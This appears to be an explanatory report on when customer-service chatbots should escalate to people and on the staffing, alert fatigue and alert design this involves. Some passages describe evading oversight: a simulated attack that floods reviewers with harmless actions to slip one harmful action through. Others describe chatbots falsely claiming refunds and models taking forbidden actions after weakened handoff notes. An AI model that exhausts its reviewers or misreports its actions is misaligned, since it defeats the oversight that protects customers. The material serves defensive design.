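DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for a language model that can either carry out its own decision or escalate it, meaning pass it to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is right, *c* the cost of a person's review, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. Going ahead costs nothing if the decision is right and *L* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Escalating always costs *c*. The model should therefore escalate when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

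*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a review costs $2, about four minutes of work at $30 an hour, and a mistake costs $20, the model should request a review when it is less than 90 per cent likely to be right (1 − 2/20). At 85 per cent, going ahead would cost $3 on average, which is more than the review. At 95 per cent the average cost falls to $1, so the model should go ahead.

The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. A model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points will go ahead whenever its real chance of being right is above 80 per cent, and the company pays for the extra mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore tested how eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, make this choice. The four main tasks were based on records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers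 would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. None of the tasks involved customer service, and each question had only two possible answers.

In the main test, each model received a case with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers used the hints and choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 81 per cent for the larger Qwen model and 92 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. For two other models it was above 100 per cent, so the fitted trend implies they would escalate more than half their decisions even when the hint indicated complete certainty.

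A threshold of 53 per cent makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 92 per cent if it costs about twelve times as much. The models had no information about either cost. Model size did not predict the threshold either, as GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had one of 91 per cent. This is a practical problem for products such as Salesforce's, in which the chatbot flags its own conversations, because switching to a different model could sharply change the number of alerts even if the company's written instructions stay the same.

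The researchers also removed the hint, so that a model's escalation rate reflected only its confidence in itself. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 per cent). Averages can hide misjudgements in both directions. GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80 per cent of the time and was actually right 78 per cent of the time, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on Wikipedia comments.

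Telling the two models the cost of a mistake helped one much more than the other. In this part of the study, a mistake cost four times as much as a review, so the correct threshold was 75 per cent. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The hint and the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
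| The hint and more time to reason | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the chance of error by its cost and compared the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 per cent, and to between 48 and 68 per cent when a mistake cost four times as much as a review. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

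Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to use an accuracy figure it was given, not to estimate its own accuracy. The furniture shop's chatbot gets no hint that it misidentifies the broken item in, say, one conversation out of ten. The shop would have to calculate that rate from its past conversations, separately for refunds, deliveries and so on, and give it to the chatbot or the monitor.

The rule also takes for granted that a review puts the mistake right. A silent alert offers no such guarantee, because the supervisor may open it too late, misread the conversation, or find that the customer has left. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, adds the chance of a repair. Let *f* be the chance that the conversation is failing and *r* the chance that a person who receives the alert repairs it. An alert pays when

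*f* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a conversation has a 30 per cent chance of failing, with $20 at stake, and a review costs $2. If the supervisor repairs half of the failing conversations she sees, the alert saves $3 on average, which is more than the review costs, so it is worth raising. If she repairs only a fifth of them, it saves $1.20 and is not worth raising. She has to repair one in three for the alert to break even. The original rule would escalate in both cases, because a 70 per cent chance of being right is below its threshold of 90 per cent. A company therefore can't tell where to set its threshold unless it knows how often its supervisors repair failing conversations. There is now some field evidence on this.

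The size of the loss matters just as much. If a customer may be about to send $2,000 to a scammer and a supervisor could prevent it half the time, an alert is worth its cost even when the chance of a scam is only one in 500. A single threshold for every topic would be far too high for that customer or far too low for someone asking about a lamp. A needless takeover can also annoy a customer who was doing fine with the chatbot, and the company should include that in the cost of an alert.

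### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 500 (5 per cent) need a person. The monitor has a recall of 80 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other conversations, which is close to how the IBM classifier from 2017 performed. It raises 400 correct alerts and 950 false ones, so its precision is about 30 per cent, and it misses the other 100 conversations that need a person. At four minutes each, the 1,350 alerts take 90 hours to read, including about 63 hours spent on conversations that did not need a person.

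The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the real share varies widely. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines 11,069 chats at Alibaba that software handled under human supervision. Supervisors took over 12.3 per cent of them on their own initiative, and only 35 per cent ran to the end without any escalation. A takeover doesn't prove that the customer needed one, but 5 per cent could be far too low for some companies. The table shows the same monitor at three companies.

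| Conversations that need a person | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 20 | 71 |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 100 | 90 |
| 12% | 960 | 880 | 52% | 240 | 123 |

When the share of conversations that need a person falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the company gets a fifth as many correct alerts, but staff still have four fifths as much to read. Finding each conversation that needed a person then takes 54 minutes of staff time, up from 13 or 14. To bring precision back to 30 per cent, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to drop from 10 per cent to about 2. Improving the chatbot can lower precision in this way, because fewer conversations go wrong while the monitor keeps flagging the same share of the good ones.

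The cost rule determines whether the reviews are worth paying for. At $2 each, they cost the middle company $2,700 a day. If supervisors repair half of the 400 failing conversations they see and each repair saves $20, the company saves $4,000, which is more than the reviews cost. At the company where 1 per cent of conversations need a person, the reviews cost $2,140 and save $800. With these figures, the monitor breaks even when about 3 per cent of conversations need a person.

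An average can make a monitor look better than it is. A precision of 30 per cent might come from some alerts that are nearly always right and many that are right one time in twenty, and the second kind loses money however good the first kind is. If the middle company made its monitor stricter, so that recall fell to 60 per cent and the false alarm rate to 2 per cent, it would have 490 alerts and 33 hours of reading, and its daily gain would rise from $1,300 to about $2,000. It would also miss 200 customers who needed help instead of 100. If each repair saved $50 instead of $20, the original, looser setting would gain more.

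### Why ninety hours of reading takes more than ninety hours of staff

If the company's chat is open for twelve hours, ninety hours of reading keeps an average of 7.5 people busy at any moment. Eight supervisors on duty are still too few, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. In a quiet spell some supervisors have nothing to read, and they can't use that time for alerts that arrive in the next rush.

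Call centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to calculate the effect. It applies to people who share one queue when requests arrive at random. If *n* is the number of people on duty, *a* the average number of them the work would keep busy, *s* the average time per request and *W* the probability that a request has to wait at all, the average wait is

*W* × *s* / (*n* − *a*)

Here *a* is 7.5 and *s* is four minutes. Erlang C gives *W* for each team size. The last column shows how many alerts would wait longer than seventy seconds, the time the furniture shop's chatbot took to cancel the desk.

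| Supervisors on duty | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 6 min 27 s | 70% |
| 9 | 51% | 1 min 21 s | 33% |
| 10 | 31% | 29 s | 15% |
| 11 | 18% | 12 s | 6% |

Adding a ninth person cuts the average wait by about five minutes, and adding an eleventh cuts it by 17 seconds. Ten supervisors are busy only three quarters of the time, and the short waits depend on their being free for the rest. Covering twelve hours with ten people on duty takes 120 staff hours. If each person can spend six hours of a shift on alerts, the company needs twenty people a day, compared with fifteen if alerts arrived at even intervals.

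*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling software that takes actions, applies the same formula to requests for human approval. If the average wait is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action, human review achieves nothing, even if the reviewer is competent and eventually reads every request. *SARC* proposes adding staff, raising fewer alerts, forbidding the action outright, or treating the request as denied when nobody can review it in time. A company that changes its alert triggers without changing its staff rota may therefore break a system that worked. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a mathematical study of services that combine chatbots with a limited staff, likewise treats how much to automate and how to allocate staff as one decision, which the company has to make while it is still learning how well the chatbots and staff each perform.

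The average wait is a weak test of this, though. With ten supervisors, the average is 29 seconds, but about one alert in seven waits longer than 70 seconds, which may be too late if the shop has only a minute or so to reverse a cancellation. A shop that wants to protect such actions should look at the slowest alerts.

The table also describes an average hour, but real days have peaks. If alerts arrived 50% faster for an hour in the evening, handling them would take 11.25 people. Ten supervisors can read 150 alerts in that hour but would receive about 169. By the end of the hour, about 19 more alerts than usual would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than seven minutes. Once alerts returned to their normal rate, the team would need another half hour to catch up.

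Alerts with a common cause are harder to handle. Erlang C assumes that alerts occur independently, but if the shop's payment system fails, every customer who wants a refund runs into the same fault. If 120 alerts arrive at once, ten supervisors will take about 45 minutes to reach the last one. Hiring extra staff for something that happens twice a year would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the software to merge alerts with the same cause, so that one supervisor can have the refunds stopped, and to sort the rest by how much is at stake instead of by arrival time.

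### What the customer sees in the meantime

Unlike a caller on hold, a customer whose conversation has set off a silent alert doesn't know that she is waiting for a person. She may keep rephrasing a request that an agent is about to settle, and she can't take the wait into account when deciding whether to stay.

The customer's wait also starts before the alert is raised. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (2022) models a service in which software tries to answer first and hands over what it can't, and points out that the time the software takes to detect its own failure adds to the total wait. Suppose the monitor raises an alert after two minutes of repetition, the alert waits 29 seconds in the queue, and the supervisor reads for four minutes before typing. The customer then spends about six and a half minutes with an unhelpful chatbot, and less than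 a tenth of that is due to the queue. At a company with enough staff, earlier detection and quicker reading would help the customer more than another supervisor would.

Some customers will have left by then. Altman's doctoral thesis at the Technion in Israel, *Emotional Load in Service Systems* (2021), used data from a contact centre where people answered customers by chat. Among customers who gave up waiting for an answer, about 30 per cent left without closing the chat window, so the software still counted them as present. A supervisor who opens an alert late may spend her four minutes on a conversation the customer has already left.

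### Several chats at once, some of them angry

One way to use the quiet minutes is to give supervisors other live chats. In *When More Is Less*, Goes, Ilk and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of multitasking among agents at a large American service firm. They combined server logs, which showed how many chats each agent had open, with transcripts and customer surveys. When agents handled more chats at once, customers waited longer between replies and agents solved fewer problems. Both made customers less satisfied, even though customers couldn't see how many other people the agent was talking to.

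In Altman's data, service agents with more chats open took longer over each reply and wrote shorter ones, but they needed fewer exchanges to finish a conversation. Altman suggests that agents hurry to close cases when they are busy. That could be efficient, but Goes and colleagues found a lower rate of solved problems, which suggests that some of those cases closed too early. The risk is greater for a supervisor, because an alert interrupts her other work and begins with a conversation she has never seen. Between alerts, it is safer for her to do work she can drop at once, such as checking finished conversations.

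Customers' anger also slows service agents down. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021), the published version of this part of the thesis, examines whether a customer's mood changes how fast an agent works. Difficult problems both anger customers and take longer to solve, so the team compared messages within the same conversation, where the problem and the agent stay the same. In the 141,654 conversations reported in the thesis, agents replied about 20 per cent (14 seconds) sooner when a customer's message was one point more positive on a sentiment program's scale. The estimate was about half as large before the team corrected for errors in the sentiment scores, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

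Conversations with negative customers also took more messages. Altman multiplied the two effects to estimate how long each kind of customer takes.

| Customer's emotion | Length of the conversation | Customers per hour for one service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 15.7 minutes | 8.9 |
| Neutral | 11.1 minutes | 12.6 |
| Positive | 7.6 minutes | 18.4 |

The hourly figures assume an average of 2.33 chats at a time, and the figure for positive customers is derived from the other numbers. These totals are less certain than the result for single replies because the researchers could only roughly account for the difficulty of the problem when estimating the number of messages.

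Monitors that look for anger send supervisors the negative customers in the top row. If all 400 correct alerts in the worked example led to takeovers, and each took as long as a full conversation with a negative customer, the takeovers would add 45 hours to the 90 hours of reading. A manager who planned for neutral customers would allow only 32 hours for takeovers. Takeovers might be shorter because they start mid-conversation, or longer if the supervisor first has to undo what the chatbot did.

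Altman and colleagues also found that slow replies, in turn, made customers more negative, which made the next reply slower, so a small change can grow. In one version of the analysis, doubling the response time lowered the customer's sentiment by 0.43 points, about half the normal spread. According to the thesis, if a tenth of the messages turned from neutral to negative, for example after a product failure, the contact centre would need 4.4 per cent more staff. With the same staff, waits grew by two minutes in a simulation.

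Altman proposes counting angry customers as more work than calm ones when assigning conversations. Altman estimates in the thesis that three neutral customers are as much work as two and a half negative ones. A product like Exotel's, which caps how many conversations one person watches, could lower the cap as customers get angrier.

### What control rooms and hospitals know about too many alarms

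No one has published a limit on how many silent alerts a supervisor can handle. Refineries and power stations have used alarm limits for decades, many of them from *Alarm Systems*, a guide by the equipment users' association EEMUA, now in its fourth edition (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the limits from an earlier edition and from international standards. In a stable plant, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. More than ten in ten minutes is an "alarm flood", which lasts until the rate drops below five per ten minutes.

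The worked example has about 19 alerts every ten minutes. Ten supervisors would get nearly two each, close to the most the guidance tolerates, and the company would need 19 on duty to meet the target of one alert each. The payment system failure, with 120 alerts for ten people, would count as a flood.

The number applies only partly to chat because it is based on how long a plant operator needs to deal with an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and watch the readings return to normal. A supervisor who reads a conversation and decides to leave it alone finishes much sooner. But each chat alert involves a new customer with a new history, whereas a plant operator already knows the equipment. Under the guidance, industries without large control rooms should set their own values.

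Many plants don't meet the limits either. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared the recommended average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. At peaks, power stations had 350 alarms in ten minutes. The British safety regulator HSE cites the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery as an example of the danger. Staff there had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion.

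The regulator's principles apply to chatbot alerts better than any number does. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires that every alarm have a defined response and that the operator have enough time to carry it out before things get worse. A sentiment rule that fires whenever a customer is slightly displeased fails the first requirement, because in most of those conversations there is nothing for the supervisor to do.

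There is more evidence from hospitals about how people respond to alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software shows a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80 per cent of these warnings. Supervisors of customer service chatbots may not ignore alerts at the same rate.

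An override can be correct, for instance when the doctor already knows about a drug interaction and is monitoring the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies. In the worked example, a perfect supervisor would dismiss 70 per cent of the alerts, because 70 per cent are false. At the company where 1 per cent of conversations need a person, she would dismiss 93 per cent. A high dismissal rate may mean that staff are tired or that the monitor is poor, and a manager can't tell which from the rate alone.

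In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend measuring it as a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in the share of alerts that get an appropriate response. A customer service team could do the same, but someone would have to review a sample of dismissed alerts and judge whether dismissing them was appropriate.

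The most useful medical study for customer service is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It followed 112 clinicians in and around New York who received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they typically got per visit, and another 10 per cent less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't fall in the months after they were introduced.

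The study compared clinicians with each other, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the difference. Still, its results suggest that repetition and crowding are the problem, more than hard work or familiarity. A monitor would produce such repeats if it put up a new card each time the same customer typed in capitals, and would avoid them by updating one card instead. Timing seems to matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some said they felt no fatigue from their system's poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them, which would be worrying if chatbot supervisors did the same.

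A supervisor whose only job is to wait for alerts about someone else's work has less reason than a doctor to resent them. Doctors get warnings about their own decisions while they are busy with a patient. The comparison with doctors fits better when an alert interrupts a service agent during her own chats.

### A reviewer who gets tired

More alerts could make customers less safe if agents run out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this in a simulation with no human participants. It covers software that writes and runs computer code, using 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A monitor gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan treats letting a forbidden action through as fifty times as bad as a false alarm. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the best policy under this weighting would be to send almost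 every action for review.

The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of the actions and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when every action was sent.

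Turan states that this pattern follows directly from the assumption about fatigue and calls for a study with real people. The assumption is severe: in the worked example, fifteen supervisors would read 90 alerts each in a day, and by this formula one with a capacity of 50 would catch only a fifth of the problems by the end of her shift. The formula also ignores breaks. Clinicians with heavier caseloads in Ancker's study showed no such decline, although seeing patients over a year is different from reading 90 alerts in a row. The simulation is a reason to check whether judgments get worse over a shift, but its percentages are no guide to staffing.

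The same model suggests that an attacker could hide one harmful action among many harmless ones, so that the reviewer is exhausted when it arrives. With a monitor that flagged 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the harmful one past the simulated reviewer 40 per cent of the time. With a monitor that flagged 26 per cent, the attack didn't work until the attacker had added about 100. In customer service, a fraudster could open dozens of angry chats about nothing and include one request for a large refund. This would work even against supervisors who never tire, because the alert about the refund would be stuck in the queue behind the others. Holding every large refund until a person has approved it would keep a shop from losing the money, though the attack would still waste some of its time.

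## What should an alert tell the service agent?

The staffing figures are based on an assumed four minutes of supervisor time per alert, much of it spent working out what has happened. A better alert could shorten that time. If it halved it, supervisors at the company with 1,350 alerts a day would spend 45 hours a day on alerts instead of 90. By the same Erlang C formula, six supervisors instead of eleven could then keep the average wait at 12 seconds. Nobody has tested whether a better alert saves that much time.

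Current products mostly pass on material and leave the agent to interpret it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a collection of design patterns for helping people understand what software has done, describes three of these products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio hands over the conversation history and related data, Intercom's chatbot Fin can add a machine-written summary, and Salesforce keeps the whole email thread for the agent who takes over. The documentation doesn't indicate that any of the three checks whether the agent has understood the case.

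### From decisions to fields

A supervisor who opens an alert has to make several decisions within seconds, and each one calls for different information.

| Decision | What the alert should contain |
|---|---|
| Is it real? | The reason for the alert, the exact messages behind it, and how often alerts of this kind are right |
| How urgent is it? | Any time limit, and what the chatbot could still do |
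| Who owns it? | The name of the person who accepted it, or a note that nobody has |
| What should I do? | The customer's aim, the actions that the company's records confirm, and a next step marked as a suggestion |
| What does the customer expect? | The chatbot's promises, and any action it claimed that the records don't confirm |

Everything else can go behind a link to the full conversation.

Most of these fields also appear in research on open handoffs, where the chatbot passes the customer to a human agent. For *Hybrid Service Recovery*, Poser, Singh and Bittner (2021) interviewed six people who handle customer inquiries or build chatbots. The interviewees wanted to see the cause of the request, the customer or order it concerned, what the chatbot had already tried, a record of the conversation, and relevant company data. Two of the six also wanted a recommended solution. The researchers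 then showed a scripted prototype to five experts, who found it useful. Most of the experts said the most important information was who or what the request concerned and what the customer wanted. *Don't Throw It Over the Fence!* (Poser, Hackbarth and Bittner, 2022), from a later project, reports that a handover screen with selected information kept mental effort manageable and helped employees start quickly. Both projects evaluated prototypes, so they are better evidence of what staff want than of what helps customers.

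A silent alert, unlike an open handoff, has to show the supervisor what the chatbot might do next, because the chatbot is still talking to the customer.

The reason for an alert works best as a fixed category with a line of detail. In the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues, a chatbot that declines to act gives a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority, so the company can count how often each one occurs. The protocol's form for handing over work at the end of a shift lists each task's status, next action, any obstacles and the policies that apply. The tasks are transferred only when the person receiving them accepts them. The same rule would suit alerts, because five supervisors could see an alert without any of them taking responsibility for it.

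### Two alerts for the same refund

In the furniture shop, the customer wanted a refund for a broken lamp and the chatbot refunded the desk. Here is a weak alert for the moment when the customer objects for the second time:

> The customer is angry about a refund (sentiment −0.8). The chatbot has apologised and processed the refund. The recommended action is to offer a 10-euro voucher.

Each statement is defensible, since the chatbot did process a refund. But a supervisor who relied on this card would think the problem was solved and the customer was just upset, so she would send the voucher while the chatbot cancelled the desk.

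A good alert for the same moment could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason | Misunderstanding: the customer has corrected the chatbot twice |
| Customer's words | 14:03, about the lamp: "It's the lamp that's broken." 14:05, about the desk: "I WANT TO KEEP THE DESK" |
| Customer's aim | Refund for the lamp (order 1182, 40 euros). Keep the desk (order 1175, 310 euros) |
| Time limit | The desk goes on the van at 15:00. The chatbot can still cancel it |
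| Hold | Stop: no change to the desk order until a service agent confirms which item is broken. If in doubt, ask the customer |
| Owner | Nobody yet |
| Confirmed in the records | Desk: 310 euros refunded at 14:02. Lamp: no refund |
| Claimed by the chatbot only | Desk: a second refund at 14:04, with no matching payment |
| Promised to the customer | Desk: 310 euros within five working days |
| Track record | Last month, 6 in 10 alerts of this kind needed a person |
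| Suggestion (unchecked) | Pause the chatbot, reverse the desk refund, refund the lamp |
| Full conversation | Link, opening at 14:02 |

Twelve rows are a lot to read in a few seconds. The card in the supervisor's list could show the first six, and show the rest when she accepts the alert.

The rows on confirmed and claimed actions need different sources. A program can look up payments in the shop's records, while a language model that has only the conversation would probably repeat a false claim of success as fact. The track record is a count of past alerts, which is safer to use than the monitor's own confidence estimate, for reasons explained below.

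The customer's aim is the hardest row to fill, because the chatbot has just got it wrong. The chatbot could ask the customer before anyone answers the alert. In *May the Guide Be With You*, Poser, Hörhold and Bittner (2023) wrote a script that a chatbot uses to collect the relevant details before a handoff. In two rounds of evaluation, people felt supported by the chatbot and gave fuller information. Asking a question such as "Which item arrived broken?" would also give the chatbot something harmless to do until the supervisor arrives.

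### When the summary is wrong

A summary saves the agent reading time, but its mistakes are hard to see. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in conversation summaries, including missing information, events in the wrong order, exaggeration, and questions that turn into statements. Suppose the lamp customer asks, "Did you refund the desk?" If the summary reads "Customer requested a refund for the desk", the chatbot's mistake looks like what the customer asked for. A summary can do as much damage by swapping two messages, so that a customer who accepted a voucher and then changed her mind seems to have accepted it in the end.

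Some of the best field evidence on summaries comes from Airbnb, whose service agents need notes on each case, partly for colleagues who may take it over. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes these notes during the conversation, as a live alert would require. Human reviewers compared machine-written summaries with the agents' own notes. In English, the software scored 0.88 out of 1 for completeness and 0.92 for truthfulness, while the agents scored 0.68 and 0.80. The software also outscored the agents in French and Spanish. A machine summary may therefore be a better briefing than a colleague's notes, though it still contains errors.

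In the study, "truthful" means faithful to the conversation. If someone tells a customer "I refunded your cleaning fee", a summary that repeats this counts as truthful even if no money has moved. A supervisor needs a stricter test that compares the summary with the payment records.

People are also poor at catching bad summaries. In another part of the study, an expert audited 522 cases, and the published scores imply that about 5 per cent of the summaries were untruthful. Human reviewers, whose verdict was the majority of three passes, caught 46 per cent of these, and GPT-4o caught 73 per cent. Most of the summaries that either of them flagged were truthful. If reviewers whose only task is to check summaries miss more than half of the errors, a supervisor with a customer waiting is unlikely to do better. Putting the customer's exact words beside the summary at least gives her something to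 check it against.

Some errors depend on the language. In French, the Airbnb software got numbers wrong, including *quatre-vingt-quatre* (84, literally "four twenties and four"). In Spanish, it missed some of the agents' solutions because verb forms vary, as with *enviaré* ("I will send"), which is a promise, and *enviaría* ("I would send"), which is only a possibility. An alert should therefore copy amounts and dates from the records and quote promises word for word.

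The notes saved some time. Airbnb introduced them at pilot sites and compared the change there with the change at other sites, where agents got a summary only at the end. Handling time fell by 3 per cent overall and by up to 9 per cent in the most complex cases, which involved three or more agents. Customers' willingness to recommend the company did not measurably change. A case with an alert resembles those complex cases because a new person joins partway through, but the study did not cover alerts.

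A company shouldn't simply reuse its case notes as alerts. Under Airbnb's guidelines for these notes, a summary can leave out the negotiation between agent and customer. This makes sense for a colleague who picks up the case next week, but an alert in the furniture shop needs to include the negotiation because the customer's two corrections reveal the mistake.

### When "must" becomes "maybe"

A summary can include every fact and still lose the instruction that mattered. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in handoffs between language models. In one of their examples, a company wants to send out a document before a deadline but lacks the required security approval. One model flags this as a reason to stop. The handoff note then lists the approval as a formality, and the model that receives the note submits a request to send the document.

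The first model identified the problem correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. The last model never chose a forbidden action when it received the original warning intact. When the note deferred responsibility for the problem, the warning lost its force in 77 per cent of runs and the last model chose a forbidden action in 61 per cent.

The team also tried repairing damaged notes by restoring four pieces of information: an instruction to stop, the condition that had to be met first, the person responsible for it, and what to do in the meantime. Restoring all four cut forbidden actions from 85 per cent to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop instruction cut them from 81 per cent to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73 per cent. The "Hold" row in the good alert contains all four pieces.

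These percentages partly reflect the set-up. Sun and colleagues told the last model to treat an explicit block as binding and a caveat as optional, and some repairs also changed the recommended action. A person might stop on reading "approval missing", or might be more rushed than the model was. The researchers also cut forbidden actions to 2 per cent without repairing the notes, by telling the last model to check its authorisation before acting. The equivalent for a shop is the approval rule for large refunds.

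### Labels and suggestions

The weak alert begins with "Angry customer", but people often disagree about whether such a label is right. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied one-sentence claims that a language model had made about contact centre conversations, such as why a customer chose a certain plan. At first, two annotators judging whether the claims were factual had an agreement score of only 0.28 out of 1. Detailed guidelines raised it to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the team removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way, which were mostly about feelings or causes. For example, one customer wrote "I'm concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, and the model's claim described the customer as frustrated, which some annotators accepted and others didn't.

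The published set retained 410 claims, of which 65 (16 per cent) were not factual. Its conversations were synthetic, but Shin and colleagues, who work at Cresta, report a similar share in real conversations.

Even an accurate sentiment label can do harm. A supervisor who expects anger may put off opening the alert, or write a defensive reply to a customer with a simple, justified complaint. Altman's finding that service agents respond more slowly to negative messages makes this plausible, though it concerned messages, not labels. The alert can instead describe what the customer did, such as "Wrote in capitals at 14:05", without judging the customer's mood. The software can still use the sentiment score to rank the queue without showing it on the card.

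Claims about why a chatbot failed have the same weakness. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that a handoff should include a plain-language account of what the software was trying to do, which trigger fired and why the handoff was necessary. The trigger is recorded, but an explanation of the failure is an interpretation, so it belongs with the suggestion at the bottom of the alert.

A suggested next step can save time, but the supervisor may check the suggestion instead of the case, which is a form of automation bias. Labelling the step as a suggestion is easy, but a busy supervisor can ignore the label. Placing the suggestion after the evidence may help more. For large sums, the shop could leave the suggestion out so that the supervisor has to reach her own view.

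### How much evidence is too much?

An alert could give the supervisor everything, including a step-by-step account of what the chatbot checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such accounts, called traces, affected five language models acting as reviewers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several conditions, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation was right in half of the trials and broke exactly one condition in the rest. The reviewer saw the request, the candidate restaurants and a set of customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, one of the customer reviews exposed the error.

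The researchers tested four levels of trace, from none to a detailed walk-through that also claimed to have double-checked the condition the wrong restaurant broke. They also varied whether each customer review named its restaurant. Without the names, moving from no trace to a detailed one cut missed errors from 1.4 to 0 per cent but raised false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) from 39 to 60 per cent. In 1,000 trials, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. A detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

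When fewer cases are bad, detailed traces cause more needless interventions for each problem they help catch. The company in the worked example gets 400 correct alerts and 950 false ones a day. If its supervisors reacted as these models did, detailed traces would help them catch about six customers' problems they would otherwise have missed, but would also cause about 200 needless interventions.

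Naming the restaurant on each review greatly reduced false alarms. With the most elaborate trace, they fell by about 32 points for a Qwen model, from 96 to 65 per cent, and by 28 and 21 points for models from Google and MiniMax. Without names, the models explained about 60 per cent of their wrong rejections by saying it was hard to tell which restaurant a review was about, a reason they never gave once names were added. Even with names, false alarms in these three models rose with the length of the trace, from 5 to 30 per cent in Google's, because the models started treating anything unproven as wrong. The trace barely affected two Claude models from Anthropic.

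The furniture shop has this labelling problem. The supervisor can't use "It still hasn't come" as evidence without knowing whether "it" is the lamp or the desk, so the good alert names the item for every quotation, payment and promise.

The study also gives a reason to distrust a monitor's stated confidence. The Qwen model's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. The confidence of Google's model was more informative, averaging 75.6 and 91.3 in the same two cases. A supervisor can't tell from the score on an alert card whether her monitor's confidence is informative, so the share of its past alerts that proved right is a better guide to whether she should trust a new one.

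Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and people could easily behave differently. A language model reads every line of a long trace, but a supervisor with a customer waiting may skip most of it and miss the one line that matters. She may also believe a chatbot's claim that it has verified everything, which would lead to more misses rather than more false alarms. The test also used simple errors and always showed the evidence against them, whereas the evidence against a false success is in the payment records. A company could test its own supervisors by giving them old alerts with and without the trace and recording misses, needless takeovers and the time each decision took.

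### What hospitals learned about handoffs

Better evidence about people comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) followed nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a fixed format called I-PASS. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points back.

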